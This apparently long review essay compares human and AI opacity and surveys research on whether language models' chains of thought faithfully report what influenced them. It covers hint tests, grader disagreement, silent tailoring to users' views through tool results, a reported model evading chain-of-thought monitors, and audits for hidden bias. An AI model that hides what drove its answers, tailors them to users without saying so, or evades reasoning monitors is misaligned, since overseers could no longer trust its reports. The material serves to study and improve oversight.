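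Human opacity is less uniform and less safe than Hill suggests. The rheumatologists Kirwan studied disagreed seriously about the same patients, and people have started wars for reasons they kept hidden. Copies of one AI system are much more alike than two doctors are, so we can learn a lot about the others by testing one.

That is reassuring about mistakes that show up in testing. Hill's more serious worry is about aims that might have no effect in ordinary cases but a large effect in unusual ones. Neither a good record nor a good justification would rule that out. We would need a faithful account of what drives the system. How much this matters depends on the system, since it is hard to see what dangerous aim a simple formula for scoring loan applications could conceal.

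### Institutions

According to Peters's summary, the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues that premise 1 wrongly compares one person's mind with one neural network, since people who make important decisions rarely work alone. Judges have to follow legal norms, and colleagues and higher courts can correct them. These arrangements may make up for the limits of individual minds. Maclure wants the law to require organisations that automate decisions to show that they can explain and justify the ones that affect people's rights, wellbeing and opportunities.

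Zerilli and colleagues anticipated part of this. They point out that appeals are limited, and that juries are as vulnerable to prejudicial publicity as judges are. They also mention a 1978 study in which people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if she gave a reason, even an empty one like having to make copies. They admit that a queue is not much like a high-level committee. Their stronger point is that comparing a group of people with a single machine is unfair, since a group may also be more transparent than a single person.

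Przegalinska makes a related complaint in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*. She thinks the claim that AI erodes rational decision-making in organisations relies on an idealised picture of how they decide without AI. Dhami's research on magistrates "passing the buck" suggests how human decisions can fall short of that picture.

Institutions can also check machines. A regulator can test a medical AI system before hospitals buy it, a doctor can review its advice, and a patient can appeal to a person. If such checks can make up for a doctor's opacity, they may also make up for a machine's. Maclure is open to this, and thinks social and institutional remedies are often more trustworthy than technical ones. His argument may therefore better support building strong institutions around AI than making the systems explain more.

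*Crooked Timber's On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs (2026)* argues, less hopefully, that the institutions we build to manage opacity also create more of it, and that the spread of language models will speed this up. A patient whose case passes through an AI system, a doctor, an auditor and an appeals panel may be better protected from mistakes but find it harder to learn why the hospital turned her down.

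### What psychology can settle

If psychologists discovered that doctors almost always know why they made a decision, premise 1 would be false and the argument of Zerilli and colleagues would fail. If they discovered that doctors never know, premise 1 would be much stronger, and Peters would have to show that people reliably later act on the reasons they invent. Psychologists could test that too, by checking whether the weights people say they give to different factors predict their next hundred decisions.

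Neither discovery would much affect Hill's argument, which depends on what AI systems might do. London's argument depends mainly on whether a system that does well in tests also does well in hospitals. Günther and Kasirzadeh's claim about responsibility would hold even if surgeons turned out to be as opaque as any neural network, because a hospital can choose its software and have it changed.

Rights are a separate matter. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention, without developing the idea, that people have a right to privacy and machines don't. Even if a scanner could read a judge's motives, it might be wrong to make her undergo a scan after every sentencing. If so, it would be fair to ask less of her than of a machine, even though she could tell us more.

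Other rights support asking more of people. If an applicant is entitled to know whether she was turned down for a job because of her race, it shouldn't matter whether a recruiter or a program rejected her. People who dislike double standards usually suggest asking less of machines, but they could also ask more of people where this doesn't require prying into anyone's mind. For example, hospitals could pool their records, compare how often they operate on patients just under and just over eighty, and show the surgeons the result.

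## How faithful are AI systems' accounts of their own reasoning?

A language model's chain of thought can help produce its answer, but an explanation requested afterwards can't, because the model has already answered. The closest human equivalents are thinking aloud, which Ericsson and Simon trusted, and explaining a decision afterwards, which they trusted much less.

Researchers have mostly tested chains of thought.

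### How the hint test works

A false chain of thought can read just as sensibly as a faithful one, so reading it isn't enough. Researchers instead plant a cue in a question and check whether a model that follows the cue says so. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this in four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
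3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of chains of thought that acknowledge a hint, among those where the hint changed the answer. If a hint changes 200 answers and 80 of the chains acknowledge it, the rate is 40%.

The model has no memory of its first attempt, so researchers can ask it the same questions twice and see which answers change. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't do this with their students, so they couldn't tell which students a word pair had influenced.

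Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young, their cues included answers suggested by a supposed expert and patterns in the position of the correct option. The cues changed models' answers, but the chains of thought rarely mentioned them.

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested two reasoning models (language models trained to write long chains of thought). Young reports that when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others, so a longer chain isn't necessarily more faithful. In another part of the study, training made models use hints more often, but their chains acknowledged this less than 2% of the time.

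### Results from twelve models

Young's own study covered 12 models from nine developers, all of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints. Five of the hints were added text, and they changed 10,276 answers. The table shows how often each hint was acknowledged in the chains of thought, according to two graders. One was Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was a word search backed up by a panel of three language models.

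| What the hint told the model | Answers changed | Acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (word search and panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had picked this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A label attached to the question listed this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grading system expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
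| This answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

According to Claude Sonnet 4's count, the chains were least likely to acknowledge an expert's opinion or the model's own supposed earlier answer. Young suggests that admitting to such influences may conflict with training models to reason independently, while the same training may encourage them to flag a stolen answer key. The study didn't test this. A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that the hint about the stolen key explicitly told the model to use the information.

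Some of the changed answers may also have been accidents, since a model can change its answer because the prompt is worded differently. The sixth hint allows a rough estimate of how many. It added no text and only moved the target answer to the top of the list, and models switched to that answer in 186 of 5,976 runs, or about 3%. If 186 of the 650 switches in the table's first row were also accidents, and none of the chains in those cases mentioned the hint, those omissions would be accurate. Excluding these cases would raise the rate from 35.5% to about 50%, which would still be the lowest in Claude Sonnet 4's column.

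Faithfulness varied more between models than between hints. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful, but in the two families where Young could compare an older model with a newer one, the newer one was more faithful.

Young also describes a 2025 study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Maier's participants similarly credited a useless hint, the twirling weight, and denied that the swinging cord had helped them. An overseer would learn about harmful influences from such a model's explanations, but little about what helps it answer correctly.

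### The working and the final answer

Reasoning models produce a chain of thought and then a final answer, and a user may read only the answer. Young searched both for words such as "professor" and found the hint acknowledged in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%.

The results don't show the systematic suppression that Young describes. The prompt told models to select exactly one answer and didn't ask them to explain it. A model that replied only "C" would count as failing to acknowledge the hint in its final answer, even though it hadn't hidden anything it was asked for. The word search was also crude, because it would count a chain that mentioned the professor and then dismissed the professor's opinion.

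Still, the final answers leave out most of the evidence that the hints influenced them. A hospital that wanted to know whether the patient's birthday had affected the AI system's advice would do better to read the chain of thought than the short recommendation.

### Why graders disagree

The share of chains of thought found to acknowledge a hint depends on how they are graded. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young compared three ways of grading the same 10,276 chains. A search for 38 word patterns found acknowledgements in 74.4%. Having a panel of three language models check the chains where the search had found nothing raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the hint was one of the reasons for the answer, found acknowledgements in only 69.7%.

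The gap was widest for the professor hint. The word search and panel counted 883 chains as acknowledging the hint when Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and the reverse happened for only 2. Suppose a chain mentions that a professor favours C, followed by a plan to work through the question independently and an argument for C from basic chemistry. A word search will detect the mention of the professor, but a stricter grader may decide that the chain presents the chemistry as the reason and the professor as an aside.

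The two graders agreed on 56.5% of the professor cases, which is hardly better than chance. Given how often each of them found an acknowledgement, they would have agreed on about 53.7% even if their verdicts had been unrelated. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. Here it is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.565 - 0.537}{1 - 0.537} \approx 0.06.$$

The choice of grader can change which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models when graded by the word search and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh when graded by Claude Sonnet 4, at 68.3%. Young's claim in *Lie to Me* that the rankings are stable across graders is hard to reconcile with this result.

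Published rates from different studies are difficult to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study, and 74.8% or 94.8% in Young's, depending on the grader. Besides the difference in grading, Young thinks that the hints in the newer study were more explicit and that the model itself may have changed. Young compared the graders only with each other, not with people's judgements, so these results don't show which grader is most accurate.

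The stricter question is the better one for an overseer, because a chain can mention a patient's age without saying that it counted.

### Hints that arrive by another route

The standard test puts the hint in the user's message, but many AI systems also use software tools to fetch emails, files and search results. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness depends on how a cue reaches the model in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*.

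Researchers gave 15 open-weight models questions with two defensible sides, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They also gave the models information about the user's views, either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer those views. Either version could appear in the user's message or in a tool result. When an answer took the user's side, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought stated an intention to tailor the answer. Merely mentioning the user's views didn't count.

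All 15 models stated this intention less often when the information came through a tool, and also when they had to infer the user's views. The difference between the two routes ranged from 8 percentage points for one model to 77 for another. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably narrow this difference.

Gema and colleagues also calculated how often a model took the user's side without saying that it was doing so. If a model takes the user's side in half of all cases and states its intention in 80% of those, the rate of silent tailoring is

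$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.8) = 0.1,$$

or one case in ten.

Some of the silent cases may not involve an unfaithful account, because a model choosing between only two sides will sometimes agree with the user by coincidence. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding cases in which the model already took a firm position without the cue, but a model with no firm position may still pick either side. Coincidence can't easily explain the difference between the routes, though, because the text of the cue was the same in both.

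A hospital's AI system would probably get the patient's age from a file it fetched with a tool. Gema and colleagues tested users' opinions rather than medical facts, so the results may not carry over, but they are a reason to test such systems with the tools they will use.

The problem may not fade as models improve. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its new GPT-6 Astra could evade monitors of its chain of thought when instructed to. Gizmodo quotes the company's finding of a "substantial decrease" in how well such monitoring works compared with earlier models.

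### Is an incomplete account unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have read too much into the hint test. A language model's answer comes from an enormous number of calculations, many of them in parallel, and any written account must omit most of them. In their view, a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete but faithful in what it includes.

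They first repeated the hint test on three fairly small models, and it marked at least 80% of the chains as unfaithful. Then they put the same chains through other tests. In one, they replaced the whole chain with three dots and checked whether the model's answer changed. If it did, the chain must have been contributing to the answer. More than 20% of the answers changed in many of their comparisons, and 60% did in one. So some of the chains mattered, but many answers stayed the same without the chain.

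Another test measured how much of the hint's influence passed through the chain. Suppose that a model has a question without a hint, along with the chain it wrote for that question, and gives answer C a probability of 10%. The researchers leave the question alone but swap in a chain that the model wrote after seeing a hint in favour of C. If the probability of C rises to 30%, the new chain has carried 20 points of influence by itself:

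$$P(C \mid \text{no hint, hinted chain}) - P(C \mid \text{no hint, original chain}) = 0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2.$$

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the researchers found an effect of this kind for all three small models on all three sets of questions, although the chains didn't mention the professor. But the effect was negative for a larger reasoning model with a hint in the question's labels.

These results are good evidence that chains of thought often help produce the answer, but they don't show that the chains are faithful in the way an overseer needs. Suppose a model builds a one-sided case for C because the professor favours C. The chain may accurately describe the steps that produced the answer, but it leaves out why the case was one-sided. Someone who read only the chain would therefore not expect the model to argue for B if the professor preferred B.

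Zaman and Srivastava also found that models sometimes mention a hint if they get enough attempts. They generated 128 chains for each question and estimated the chance that at least one in a given number would mention the hint. With 16 attempts at questions with the professor hint, that chance was nearly 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. For the other kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference to the small models. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

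The 90% sounds more reassuring than it is. If each chain has a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the probability that at least one of 16 will do so is

$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89.$$

That model would leave the professor out 87% of the time, and an overseer will usually read one chain, not sixteen. Zaman and Srivastava answer a similar worry by noting that the rate rose sharply for one kind of hint and stayed flat for others, which they think would be surprising if the mentions were due to luck. But we would also expect a flat rate if the chance of a mention in each attempt is close to zero.

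Their grader was also weak, as they acknowledge. Only 36% of the chains it flagged as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of all the chains that mentioned the hint. They repeated two of their tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

Part of the disagreement is about what "faithful" should mean. The hint test can show that a model left something out, but not whether the rest of its chain of thought is accurate. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a low score doesn't prove a model made up its reasoning, but the omission still matters to anyone who needs to predict the model's next decision.

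*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research suggesting that chains of thought tend to be faithful when a model depends on them to perform well. It also cites a study in which models carried on writing long after their answer was fixed. If this pattern holds, testing models on questions they can answer without any working may make chains of thought look less faithful than they are on harder tasks. A model may or may not need its chain of thought to make a recommendation about surgery, and the length of the chain won't show whether it did.

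### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic also studied an explanation that a model gave after it had answered. In 2025 its researchers traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the total, and another calculated that the last digit was 5, because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they produced the correct answer, 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

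ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic's Claude Thinks* attributes the mismatch to the model's training. The model learned how people describe addition from human-written text, but it developed its own way of adding, and nobody taught it to describe that. ByteByteGo concludes that the model's internal strategies aren't accessible to whatever writes its explanations. The example doesn't establish this, because one false explanation shows only that the model didn't report its strategy on that occasion.

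The example fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory of human explanations well. Someone who knew nothing about the model's internals and had to guess how it added two numbers would probably also have described the schoolbook method. The explanation is also a good justification of the answer, because carrying the 1 does lead to 95, even though the model got there in another way.

The model's reply may be innocent, because "How did you do that?" can be a request for a method that works. Bortolotti's Swati took "why?" in a similar way, and a parent who knows at once that 36 and 59 make 95 might explain the carrying to a child who asked. We also can't infer from one kind of sum in one model how often explanations go wrong. The case is still valuable because the researchers had evidence about the process itself, whereas a hint test shows only that a particular cue changed the outcome.

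### Swapping people's choices between AI answers

Researchers have also tried to repeat the choice-blindness experiments with AI. Developers train language models partly on ratings from people who compare two AI answers and pick the better one. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) first asked whether these raters would notice if someone reversed their choices.

Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers online. After four of these choices, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to explain why it was better. They objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). One person had chosen an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. When the page showed the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the person praised it for giving "specific and accurate information" about how bright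 the object was.

Only 42 of the 200 explanations, or 21%, clearly drew on the answer that Wu had swapped in. Another 69 fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, and 71 were too vague to classify. McLaughlin and Somerville had similarly found that most people who missed a swap of pension funds still described the fund they had originally picked.

The 91% probably overstates how many swaps people failed to notice, too. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person's written explanation explicitly said the answer was the wrong one. But 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had never objected to the trick described it in a questionnaire at the end. Many of the choices may also have been close, since participants agreed with earlier raters of the same pairs only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

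### Telling models that they chose the other answer

Wu then gave fifteen language models a version of the test. Each model chose between two answers and explained its choice. In the next message, Wu told the model it had preferred the other answer and asked what made that one better. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

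Most models could catch the swap without knowing their own choices better than people do. The conversation each model was processing included both answers, along with its choice and its reasons, so it could compare the new message with the earlier text. Wu's human participants had no transcript. They saw a single answer and had to remember whether they had picked it, as people did in the original photograph swaps. A fairer test would let people keep a written record of each choice and its reasons, and they would surely catch many more swaps.

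To see how much the models relied on that text, Wu removed the reasons from the first reply and left only the choice. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted 51.7% of the false statements, up from 1.5%. The acceptance rate rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, while six still caught nearly every false statement. Wu interprets this to mean that some models compare the statement with the reasons they wrote earlier, while others go back to the two answers.

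Missing text can't be the whole explanation for DeepSeek-R1's result, because the letter of its choice was still in the conversation. The model may have gone along with the user. In another of Wu's tests, the user described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model gave in 91.4% of the time. So a model that accepts a false statement about its choice may still have noticed that it was false. Moore and Haggard raised the same doubt about the people in the photograph experiments.

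In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) provide separate evidence that a visible record affects what a model does next. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities and then let it reconsider its answer, usually after giving it advice that supposedly came from another model. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. The visible answer seems to have worked as both a memory and a commitment, but anyone reading the conversation could have seen it too.

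Wu's paper is a small preprint by a single author, and language models did much of the classifying of responses. The fifteen models it tested were older than the leading models of late 2026. The results are more useful for showing what such a test can and can't measure than for estimating how today's models would do.

### Words that the model didn't choose

A better test of introspection would keep the conversation the same and change only what happens inside the model, as Jack Lindsey did at Anthropic in 2025. He inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply and then asked the model whether the word was intentional. The model usually answered that it was not. But if he had also altered the model's internal activity beforehand to represent that word, the model was more likely to answer that it was.

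The text was the same in both situations, so an observer who had read only the conversation couldn't have told them apart. The model's answer must therefore have depended on something about its internal state, which is closer to introspection than anything in Wu's tests. But this is still far from identifying why the model made a decision. A person can be sure that he meant to say "surgery" without any idea what made him recommend it.

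The ability also seems unreliable. Wu cites Lindsey's finding that even the best models detected only about 20% of the concepts he had inserted into their internal activity.

### Would people do better on a hint test?

None of these researchers gave the hint test to people, so comparing Young's overall rate of 69.7% with a figure from a human experiment would not show whether people or AI systems explain their reasoning more faithfully.

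In the closest human studies, with Maier's swinging cord and Nisbett and Wilson's word pairs, people mentioned the influence less often than the models did. But those influences were much easier to miss, and people had to recall them afterwards. The models were given a sentence that named an answer and could refer to it while they worked. A person who read that a Stanford professor favoured C, and then chose C, might well mention the professor.

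To make the comparison fairer, researchers could give people the same questions and ask them to think aloud. People asked a question twice would remember their first answer, so researchers would have to show the professor's hint to a random half of the group. Comparing the two halves would show roughly how many people the hint had influenced, but not which ones.

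## What can be asked of an AI system that cannot be asked of a person?

An AI system can judge the same file twice without remembering the first time. Hint tests rely on this, and an employer or hospital could rely on it for ordinary decisions too, to find out which facts mattered and whether the system's explanations mentioned them. Researchers can also look inside an AI system while it works and train it to describe itself more accurately, but so far these methods are less dependable.

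### Judging the same file twice

Suppose an employer uses a language model to decide which job applicants to interview. A manager wants to know how much a referee's comment that an applicant "can be difficult" affects the decision. She has the model judge each of 1,000 files twice, in separate conversations, once with the comment and once without it. The decision changes in 200 files. She then reads the explanations the model gave for those files when the comment was included, and 50 of them mention it as a reason.

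The apparent disclosure rate of 25% may count some changes that the comment didn't cause, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can decide differently on the same file. When the manager runs the 1,000 files again without changing anything, 40 decisions come out differently. About 40 of the original 200 changes were therefore probably random, which leaves about 160 due to the comment.

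She can't tell which changes were accidents. If none of those 40 accounts mentioned the comment, all 50 mentions belong to the 160 cases where it mattered. If all 40 mentioned it, only 10 do. So the disclosure rate is somewhere between

$$\frac{50-40}{160} \approx 6\% \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{50}{160} \approx 31\%.$$

Even the higher figure means that the model usually left out a comment that had changed its decision.

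The manager could narrow the range by having the model judge both versions of each file 30 times. If it rejects an applicant 27 times with the comment and 3 times without it, the comment almost certainly matters for that applicant. She could also replace the critical comment with a bland one, in case the model is reacting to a longer file. Some facts are hard to change on their own. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of a security system that works from pictures of faces. Testing it for gender bias would require a second face that differs from the first only in gender.

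### Why the test doesn't work on people

A recruiter who has read the referee's comment can't judge the file again as if she hadn't. The usual solution is to give the same file to many recruiters and show the comment to a random half. Suppose 300 of the 500 recruiters who don't see the comment would interview the applicant, but only 220 of the 500 who see it would. If the comment didn't persuade anyone to interview the applicant, it put off about 80 of the 500 who saw it.

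Of the recruiters who saw the comment, 280 turned the applicant down, and about 200 of them would have done so anyway. The comment put off the other 80 or so, but the experiment gives only a group average, so it doesn't identify them. If 50 of the 280 mention the comment, anywhere from none to all of those 50 might be among the 80. The disclosure rate, the share of the 80 who mention the comment, could then be anything from 0% to 63%, and asking more recruiters wouldn't narrow that range much.

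An employer could learn more about one recruiter by giving her hundreds of different files and adding the comment to a random half. That would show how much such comments usually influence her, but not which decisions they changed. Or the employer could wait until she has forgotten the files, then show them to her again with the comment added or removed. But Kirwan and Currey's rheumatologists were far from consistent when they judged the same patients a year apart, so it would be hard to tell whether the comment had changed any one decision.

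### Proving discrimination

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that discrimination should be easier to prove in court when an algorithm makes the decision than when a person does. A manager who turned down a woman may lie about whether he would have hired a man with the same CV, and even an honest manager may not know. Statistics can't always settle the matter either. If a firm has hired ten people in five years and twenty qualifications might matter, there may be nobody similar enough to compare her with.

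Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two algorithms, a "screener" that scores applicants and a "trainer" that builds the screener from past data. An investigator can run the screener again with an applicant's sex changed, and can also check what the trainer built it to predict. A police force that trains its screener to predict arrests will favour different applicants from one that trains it to predict how well officers get on with the public. If the force trained its screener to predict whom it had hired before, the screener may have copied the prejudices of earlier managers. An investigator with the data can also repeat the training. If her screener predicts much better than the force's, the force may have tampered with its own.

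Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require firms to store the training data and every part of the algorithm, and they warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Their argument assumes a fixed system that an investigator can go back to, and it only partly fits language models. An employer who rents a general-purpose model can run applicants' files through it as often as she likes, as long as the seller keeps that version available. But she usually can't see the data it was trained on, and developers don't train such models to predict one outcome, like arrests, that a court could examine.

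*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an audit of language models that make hiring, loan and university admission decisions. The researchers looked for factors that changed a model's decisions but didn't appear in its chain of thought. For loans, they used 2,500 invented applications. Accidental changes should turn about as many rejections into approvals as approvals into rejections, so they counted a factor only if its changes went clearly more in one direction. They also set a stricter threshold because they were testing many factors at once. In the hiring decisions, they found some factors that affected a model's decisions but didn't appear in its chain of thought. Other factors also had an effect, but the researchers didn't count them because they did appear there.

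### Finding influences that nobody suspects

This kind of audit can only catch factors that somebody thinks to test. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the search for those factors. Their system collects 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, many of them from real users. A second language model looks for odd behaviour in the responses, guesses at causes, and tests them by editing the prompt, usually in 5 to 15 experiments, each with fresh responses.

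In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain code that picks a random whole number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses it gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", although "max" wasn't the largest possible result. When the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt said "hooked on being accepted" rather than "love being accepted".

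Few people would have thought to ask about those words. An investigation costs about $1 to $2, so a company could afford thousands of them. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the explanations are probably partly wrong or miss an important cause, and the researchers themselves rely only on the measured effects of the edits. They also excluded unstable behaviour from their main tests, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. Such a change may have no reason that anyone could put into words.

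### Looking inside the model

Running a file again shows that a fact made a difference, but not how. Anyone who has a copy of a language model can also record and change the numbers inside it as it works. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) describes a method called activation patching. A model reads "Paris is the capital of" and predicts "France". Researchers then run it on "Rome is the capital of", copy some of the internal numbers from that run into the Paris run, and check whether the prediction changes to "Italy". If it does, those numbers carried information that the prediction depended on.

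In the bypass example, researchers could run the patient's file with her age as 79 and as 80, then copy the numbers that represent her age from one run into the other. If the AI system's advice changed, its claim that age made no difference would be false. They could test whether her kidney results contributed in the same way. But they couldn't confirm that the kidney results were the main or only reason without testing everything else that might have mattered.

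Other tools are designed to describe a model's internal numbers in words. Karvonen and colleagues tested three that had worked well in earlier research. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation with another model and a claim about that model, such as that renaming the code's inputs would change its answer, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. Sometimes Claude could also use one of the tools to examine the other model's internals. None of the tools made Claude's predictions more accurate, and the same was true of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

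The tools' descriptions usually included both the factor and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For one of the tools, the descriptions stated a link of the form "X causes Y" for only 0.6% of the true claims. In the earlier research, developers had trained a strange habit or secret into a model, and traces of it stood out because nothing in the conversation explained them. In ordinary decisions, the cause is already in the text. A doctor learns little from a tool that reports that the model is representing the patient's age, since the age is in the file.

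Looking inside may still be useful. Karvonen and colleagues let the tools read the internal numbers but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result Claude had to predict. The internal numbers might also hold the information in a form that these tools miss. But a hospital can't yet use such a tool to confirm why an AI system advised against surgery.

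That is unfortunate, because developers most want to look inside a model when rerunning the test can't give a clear answer. For example, a model may behave well because it has detected that it is being tested, without any sign of this in its output. If that happens in an audit, the results may not apply to real patients.

Much of what happens inside a model also remains unexplained. Researchers label patterns of internal activity by the kind of text that activates them, such as the names of cities. Li and colleagues tested the standard labels for a fairly small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by having a program use them to predict when each pattern would be active. The predictions correlated with the real activity at only 0.43 on average, though some of the error may have come from the program. A complete record of the model's calculations wouldn't solve the problem, because it would be too long for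 a person to read. A model of this size has about eight billion adjustable numbers and uses nearly all of them for each piece of a word it writes, so reading the calculations for a single piece at one per second would take about 250 years.

### Training models to report their own weights

Researchers have tried to help people judge better by telling them the weights fitted to their own judgments, with mixed results. With a language model, researchers can give thousands of corrections and then test whether the model's accounts of itself have improved.

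In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini preferences that the models couldn't have guessed. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five ways, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers randomly set the weight he gave each attribute, so he was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They trained the models on 50 choices by each character without showing them these weights. Then they asked the models to choose on each character's behalf and, in separate conversations, to say how much each attribute counted for that character.

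The table shows how closely the models' stated weights correlated with their fitted weights.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from the training choices, before practice at reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same kind of weights, after practice on other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The models' own preferences, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The models' own preferences, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

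For practice, the researchers gave the models examples of correct reports about half of the characters, then tested the models on the other half. For the last two rows, the models chose on behalf of 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had taught them.

The 0.54 can't come from common sense, because the models' answers before the training were almost unrelated to the new weights. Common sense could account for more of the 0.46, since a model might guess what most people want in a flat and also choose accordingly. The improvement to 0.71 is more impressive, though the practice may have partly taught the models how to use the scale.

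Plunkett and colleagues point out that the trained models did about as well as the people choosing homes in Morris and colleagues' studies, whose correlations averaged about 0.80. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the models reported five weights for each choice and the people reported nine. The models' correlation also pools hundreds of weights from different characters, whereas the human figure averages the correlations of individual people. The people, unlike the models, had no training. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect, because learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught the models to describe him correctly.

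### Does the model know something an outsider doesn't?

Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to predict whether removing a hint from a question would change its answer and, if so, to what. It got both parts right 8.9% of the time before training and 83.4% afterwards. Llama 3.1 8B, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen, reached only 58.1%. Qwen was also better than Llama at predicting the effects of patching Qwen's internals, by 64.0% to 54.1%.

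We would expect introspection to give a model an advantage over an outsider with the same training. But Qwen could also have predicted how it would answer without the hint by working out the answer again, which Llama would have done differently. That would be a kind of self-knowledge, but an overseer could learn the same thing by removing the hint herself.

Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained Qwen and Llama to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour and each other's, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The results may differ because Karvonen and colleagues used the varied behaviour that their automated system had found, not only hints. Li and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen to describe the original, but training changes a model, so the copy may not describe itself equally well.

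An overseer might benefit if outsiders can explain an AI system's decisions as well as the system can. A hospital could then have an independent company train a separate model to explain the system's advice, and wouldn't have to rely on the system's own explanation.

### How far the training carries over

A trained model is useful only if it can also report influences its training didn't cover. Karvonen and colleagues' models improved on new kinds of conversation, and on hints, which they had never practised with. They became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 was from reading the same conversations. But in these tests the models were given a possible cause and only had to say yes or no.

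The researchers had mixed results when they trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words. A large version of Qwen improved from 59% to 68% at naming the hint that had influenced it, while the small version didn't improve. On other behaviour, the trained explanations helped weaker models predict what the explaining model would do but misled stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues also mention a training method by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 on ordinary test questions.

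In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) rewarded two small models for mentioning a factor if it had changed their decision, and for leaving it out if it hadn't. For example, the researchers might add the word "secretly" to a story about a man who stays late to finish a colleague's report. If the added word leads the model to answer that he wants to take the credit, its explanation should mention "secretly".

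The reward for leaving things out matters because a model could otherwise score well by mentioning everything. In the employer's audit, 50 of the 200 accounts mentioned the comment when the decision changed. If 200 of the other 800 accounts mentioned it too, the share would be 25% in both groups, and a mention would tell the manager nothing. If only 40 of the 800 did, the correlation between mentioning the comment and a changed decision would be

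$$\frac{50 \times 760 - 150 \times 40}{\sqrt{200 \times 800 \times 90 \times 910}} \approx 0.28.$$

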